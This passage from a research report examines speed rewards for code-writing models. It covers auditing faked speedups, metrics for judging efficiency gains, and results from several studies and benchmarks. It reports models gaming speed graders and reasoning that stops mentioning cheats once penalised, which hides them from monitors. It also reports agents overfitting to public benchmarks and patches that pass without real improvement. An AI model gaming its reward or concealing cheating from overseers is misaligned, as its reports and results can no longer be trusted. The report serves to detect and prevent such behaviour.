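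The cheating in Jiang and colleagues' study also came largely from the prompts, which permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. A habit that comes from the prompt may be easier to remove than one that training keeps rewarding. Their result shows that a specialised detector can work as a penalty, but it is weaker evidence that one would work on a policy that discovers its own ways to fake a speedup.

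Penalising a model's written reasoning can also lead it to stop mentioning a cheat while still cheating. Google saw signs of this in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as a reason for not penalising reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

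If those solution features track the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats for every 100 before, but the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had decreased.

Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward calculation had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Hiding the reasoning from the detector may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains that a model's answer follows from its reasoning, so a penalty on the answer can also favour reasoning that looks innocent.

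METR recommends using a detector to find exploits and then repairing the scoring function, without punishing the model. This is the safer default for a speed reward. Once the grader times all the GPU's queues, moving work to another queue doesn't raise the reward, and there is no detector to evade. If a repair takes time, the trainer can leave confirmed cheats out of the update, which gives the policy less information about the detector than a penalty does. Keeping one detector out of training also helps, because training then doesn't reward the policy for evading it.

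### Auditing a suspicious speedup

The audit should start with the cheapest explanations, since many large speedups turn out to be faulty measurements or faulty tasks.

1. **Hold the result.** Save the program, its inputs, the grader's version and the raw timings, and keep the attempt out of the update until the audit ends.
2. **Check both times.** Suppose the grader reports a speedup of 12, from a reference time of 6 seconds and a program time of 0.5. If the reference normally takes 1 second, the real speedup is 2, and something slowed the reference down.
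3. **Time it elsewhere.** Run both programs in separate processes on an idle machine, and check the times against an outside clock and the hardware limit, as in the previous section.
4. **Change the inputs.** Use new values and several permitted sizes, and check every output as well as the time. Include the awkward cases that a program might skip.
5. **Find where the time went.** Profile both programs, then undo the change that supposedly saved the time. If the program stays just as fast, the explanation is wrong.
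6. **Get a judgement.** Give the case file to several different models, and then to a person who knows the task. The reviewers should apply the previous section's test of whether a user would get the same saving.
7. **Repair the cause.** If the grader or the task is at fault, fix it, and confirm that a varied set of honest programs still passes. Then rescore earlier attempts, because the same trick may already have earned rewards without setting off an alarm.

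Reviewers should also audit a random sample of the programs that no detector flagged. If they find no fakes among 300, the true rate of fakes among unflagged programs is probably below 1%. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, they would have to review about 3,000 and find none.

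## Judging whether the trained model writes cheaper code

An audit can confirm that one program's speedup is real. Testing whether training improved the model requires running it on tasks it wasn't trained on, then summarising thousands of timings in a few numbers. Evaluators can reach opposite conclusions depending on which summary numbers they use.

### What the common measures hide

Suppose two models and a human expert each try to speed up the same five programs. The table gives their speedups over the original programs.

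| Task | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Mean speedup | 4.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Wins, A against B | – | 1 | 4 |

A left four of the five programs exactly as slow as before, while B made all four faster. A's mean speedup is still more than twice B's, and higher than the expert's, because A made the fifth program 40 times faster. That speedup could come from a brilliant idea, a timing error or an original program so wasteful that almost any rewrite would be much faster. *PERFOPT-Bench (2026)*, a test of coding agents on twelve optimisation tasks, warns that large raw speedups can come from measurement errors, shortcuts or code fitted to the visible tests.

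A count of head-to-head wins is hardly affected by outliers, but it gives a 1% speedup the same weight as a tenfold one. It also usually covers only the tasks that both models solve, so a model isn't penalised for failing more often. An average over each model's own passing programs also leaves out failures, a fault that Rajput and Sharma's CARET metric was designed to avoid.

Another measure is the share of all attempts that are correct and fast enough to rank in the fastest x% of human solutions. It penalises failures and limits the effect of outliers. However, it doesn't register a change in speed unless the change moves a program across the x% cutoff, and it depends on which human solutions are in the collection.

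The share of an expert's speedup adjusts for how much room each task leaves for improvement. If the expert makes a program 5 times as fast and the model makes it 1.2 times as fast, the share is 1.2 / 5, or 0.24. This measure requires a good expert solution for every task, though for GPU kernels the standard can be the hardware limit instead. The overall score also depends heavily on how the shares are averaged.

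### Gains on new contest problems

Chambon and colleagues tested their models on the 302 DMC-Optim problems they had kept out of training, drawing 20 programs per problem from each model. The table gives the percentage of programs that were both correct and fast enough to rank in the faster half of human solutions. The speed reward is the one with its pass mark set at the fastest 30% of human solutions.

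| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 18.0 | 21.1 | 30.7 |
| Correctness only, new tests | 20.6 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Speed reward, new tests | 31.3 | 39.6 | 50.4 |
| Part of the gain from new tests alone | 20% | 41% | 25% |

The gap between the second and third rows, 11 to 15 points, is the fair measure of the speed reward's effect. The headline comparison, between the first and third rows, also includes the gain from the new tests.

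These percentages reflect both speed and correctness. After ordinary training on the original tests, 69.8% of CWM's programs were correct, so about 44% of the correct ones were in the faster half. With the speed reward, about 72% of the correct ones were. A correct human solution picked at random has a 50% chance of being in the faster half, so the model was slightly slower than a typical contestant after ordinary training and clearly faster with the speed reward. Very fast programs remained rare, though the share that were correct and in the fastest tenth rose from 3.3% to 9.8%.

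CWM gained less on hard problems (21.9% to 30.6%) than on easy ones (31.9% to 51.3%). When Qwen 2.5 32B was trained on correctness alone, it solved more problems between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, but its share in the faster half fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. With the speed reward, that share rose from 23.4% to 39.6%.

A model could improve on single attempts just by writing more often the fast programs that it already wrote occasionally. To test this, Chambon and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If m of the n sampled programs succeed, then:

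chance of at least one success in k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. With 2 successes among 20 programs, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 43,758 / 184,756, or 76%. On the 7B model, this measure rose from 41.1% to 56.1% for the faster half and from 7.4% to 18.6% for the fastest tenth. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned new ways to write fast code, which is plausible. But ten attempts would usually miss a program that the original model writes once in a hundred tries, so that model may have been capable of more than the test measured.

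The speed reward also ranked programs against human solutions, so this measure might favour models trained with it. The researchers therefore scored the 7B models under 60 different criteria, including time limits and selected tests. The model trained with the pass mark at the fastest 30% scored within one point of the best model on 52 criteria, and the model trained with it at the fastest 50% did so on 58. Weaker models often looked better under criteria that resembled their own training reward, so testing a model only with its reward function is likely to overstate its performance.

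### How much of the gain could be chance

For two finished CWM runs, as for the 7B runs compared earlier, chance differences in training put a 95% margin of about ±2.0 points on the gap between their scores for the faster half. Testing on a different set of 302 problems would add a margin of ±4.3. Since independent errors combine as squares:

combined margin = √(2.0² + 4.3²) = 4.7 points

CWM gained 14.8 points over correctness-only training on the new tests, about three times that margin. The 4.9 points it gained from the new tests alone barely exceed the margin. Halfway through training, the margin on one CWM run is ±4.4 points, so two runs at that stage would have to differ by more than 6 points for the gap to mean much.

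These margins don't account for selection bias. The researchers chose their best rewards after comparing many on the same 302 problems, and the top scores in such a comparison are usually a little too high by chance. The bias is probably small here because the same rewards also did well on two larger models.

### Transfer to LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench's tests are too short to rank programs reliably against human ones, so Chambon and colleagues compared models head to head. For each problem, they took 20 programs from each model, picked each model's median-speed program among those that passed, and compared the two programs' total running times, leaving out ties. The baseline was always the same model after correctness-only training on the original tests, so a 50% win rate means no difference.

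| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, new tests | 62.1% | 72.5% | 69.3% |
| Speed reward, new tests | 68.5% | 72.9% | 82.9% |

CWM's win rate was about 83%, but more than half of its rise above 50% also appeared without the speed reward. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the speed reward added almost nothing on this measure. When the researchers compared each model's fastest passing program out of 20, however, the speed reward raised Qwen's win rate from 52.3% to 61.9%. CWM's win rate on this stricter comparison was 66.3%, so drawing more programs from an ordinary model recovers part of the speed gain.

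The training also slightly reduced correctness, by the 2.5 to 3.6 points on single attempts described earlier. Given ten attempts, CWM solved 65.6% of the problems, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary version. Chambon and colleagues expect longer training to close the remaining gap on single attempts, but they have not yet shown this.

### Quicker input handling or better algorithms

To find out how the programs had become faster, the researchers compared the two CWM models' fastest passing programs for each DMC-Optim test problem. They dropped problems that either model had failed and pairs whose speeds differed by less than 1%, which left 224 pairs. The speed-trained model had written the faster program in 200 of them. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then assessed each pair ten times, picking the faster program and explaining its choice without being told which model had written which.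 The researchers kept its explanation only if it had picked the faster program at least three times, which left 174 pairs.

In 47% of those pairs, the speed-trained model won by handling input and output more quickly. In another 34%, it won through small savings such as stopping a loop early, tightening its bounds or avoiding temporary lists. Refinements to the algorithm and mathematical shortcuts each accounted for 6%, better data structures for 2% and a completely different algorithm for 1%.

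The judge also decided whether the faster program's running time grew more slowly with input size, as with the linear and quadratic programs at the start of this report. The speed-trained model beat the ordinary model with such an improvement in 13% of pairs, and the fastest human solutions did so in 22%. Those human solutions beat the speed-trained model in 153 of 227 direct comparisons.

These figures probably understate the share of better algorithms slightly. A faster way of reading input is easy to spot, so the 50 pairs the judge could not classify may contain more of the subtle improvements. The judge also picked the faster program only 68% of the time, although a manual check found that 94.8% of its verdicts on growth were right for the pairs the researchers kept. An error rate of 5% would affect about 9 pairs, compared with the roughly 23 pairs that make up the 13%, so the true share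 could easily be a few points higher or lower.

The mix of improvements matters to anyone hoping for lower running costs. Contest programs read their data as text, and on large inputs a Python program can spend much of its time doing so. Faster reading doesn't help a library function that receives its data already in memory. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size helps such a function far more, because the saving increases with the amount of data. Chambon and colleagues suggest rewards that take the type of improvement into account. The reward they used gives the same credit for any improvement that reaches the pass mark, and faster input handling is often the easiest way to reach it.

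### A thesis that found no consistent speedup

Curti's master's thesis, *An LLM-based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Code Optimization* (Politecnico di Milano, 2024–2025), reported much less encouraging results. Curti trained two families of open code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on ACEOB, a collection of slow and fast versions of contest programs. Curti first trained the models to imitate the fast versions, then used GRPO with rewards based on how their programs ran. Reinforcement learning made the programs correct more often but worsened their memory use, and neither stage consistently reduced running time.

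Timing noise is the most likely reason. Curti says execution time is inherently noisy, especially for short programs, and reports that the correctness reward quickly reached its maximum. Once nearly every attempt gets the full correctness reward, the remaining differences in reward within a group come from measured compute use. If those differences are mostly noise, GRPO reinforces attempts more or less at random.

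Chambon and colleagues got a similar result before they changed their set-up. When they added raw running time to the reward and kept the original short tests, 18.0 to 18.9% of the 7B model's programs were correct and in the faster half, compared with 18.0% without the running-time term. The gains appeared only when they used larger inputs, isolated processor cores and a different reward. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

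Other differences may have contributed. Curti's models edited an existing program and had already been trained on fast versions of similar programs, which may have left them less to learn. Chambon and colleagues' models wrote each program from the problem statement, after training on worked reasoning. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

Curti concludes that models can reliably learn optimisation patterns from examples alone, because the models' programs came to resemble the fast reference programs and used less memory. But running times did not improve consistently, so resemblance to fast code is a poor substitute for measuring running time.

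### Whole repositories

Contest problems fit in one file. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, instead gave agents 498 slow workloads from nine large Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. The agent has to change the library so that the workload runs faster and the existing tests still pass. Its score on each task is its share of the expert's speedup, and a harmonic mean combines the N tasks:

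score = N / sum of (1 / share)

A patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup at all, and no share can fall below 0.001.

The leaderboard for GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, counts a task as solved if the patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the human speedup. The agent sees one example workload and is asked, in the prompt reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, not to tune the code to that workload's inputs. *PerfAgent* (2026) notes that GSO has hidden tests, unlike SWE-fficiency.

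The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent matches the expert on four tasks out of five and breaks the fifth, on which the expert achieved a speedup of 100. Its GSO-style score is 80%, but its harmonic mean is 5 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 100), or 0.048. A second agent that gets half of the expert's speedup on every task has a GSO-style score of 0%, because it never reaches the pass mark, and a harmonic mean of 0.5.

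GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks, so its overall score of 0.148, or about 15% of the expert's speedup, badly misdescribes its performance. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* finds that the worst ten of the 498 tasks make up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum used to calculate the score, depending on the agent. If the lowest possible share of the expert's speedup on each task is raised to 0.5, GPT-5.2 scores 0.944. Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 0.225 to 0.904 but falls from first place to third among eight agents. A floor of 0.5 is too lenient for real use, though, because a patch that breaks the library then counts the same as one that gets half of the expert's speedup.

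Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. Chambon and colleagues cite a score of 4.1% of expert speedup for Claude 4.5 Sonnet when SWE-fficiency came out in 2025. The same model scores 11.6% in the 2026 version of the SWE-fficiency paper, so part of the apparent progress does not come from better models. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score in that version, at 22.5%. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, a third-party tracker, lists MiniMax M3 at 34.8%, but it covers no other models, so it does not show which model is best.

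Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25% on GSO, according to the benchmark's update in late 2025. By July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, a difference of only four tasks. Settings matter at least as much, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 33.3% in one entry and 42.4% in another labelled "high". Shetty and Jain found that some patches pass without a genuine improvement, so GSO also publishes a score that excludes detected hacks.

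These benchmarks may soon stop separating the best agents. Across ten public sets of patches, at least one patch matched or beat the expert's speed on 384 of the 450 tasks with stable timings. On most of the others, the best patch was close to the expert's speed. The scores also compare general-purpose models that differ in many ways. To measure what a speed reward adds, a trainer would have to benchmark the same model trained with and without that reward.

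### What contest problems cannot show

An agent working on a large project has to find the slow code before it can improve it, whereas in a contest the slow code is the program the model has just written. Ma and colleagues calculated that more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents also tended to stop once they had found any measurable speedup. On one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow data conversion altogether and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that works only when no values are missing, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast.

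Contest problems also state the largest possible input, while a real library's workload depends on its users. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month improving a text-search engine against a public set of benchmarks. The agent fitted the engine heavily to those benchmarks. It generalised its changes enough to get acceptable results on a hidden benchmark only after it was warned that one existed.

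A speed reward can lead a model to change the exact library behaviour that other code depends on. Some agents in Ma and colleagues' study replaced a numpy function for the whole program, which sped up the timed workload but could break unrelated code. Chambon and colleagues noticed that their trained models left out class wrappers and other structure that LiveCodeBench expects, because it takes a little time and their training tests never required it. They had to test the models in a format that did not need the wrappers. A company that called these programs through a fixed interface would have found many of them unusable.

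Maintainers also have to accept a change before it saves any compute, but a merge is weak evidence of a speedup. *Merged, Not Measured (2026)* cites an earlier study in which only 45.7% of 324 agent-written performance changes described any validation, compared with 63.6% of 83 human-written ones.

### A checklist for a claimed efficiency gain

1. Find the comparison model. It should have had the same tests and the same amount of training, with a reward for correctness alone. Otherwise, better tests may explain much of the gain.
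2. Check that failed programs count against the score, and look up the change in correctness separately. If the speeds cover only passing programs, both models should be compared on the same problems.
3. Look for the median and the spread alongside any mean speedup. If a few tasks account for most of the gain, read those programs.
4. Ask how many attempts each figure allows. The fastest of 20 programs says little about the one that a user will get.
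5. Compare the gain with the variation between training runs and between sets of test problems. A 3-point gain from one run on 300 problems could easily be chance.
6. Make sure that two scores from the same benchmark use the same formula, agent software and effort setting before treating the difference as progress.
7. Look for timings on hidden workloads of realistic sizes, taken with a different timer from the one used in training.
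8. Read a sample of the faster programs to see where the time went, and whether that saving would exist in the code that the model will actually write.
9. Check the costs that the reward left out, such as memory, processor time across all cores and the agent's own tokens.
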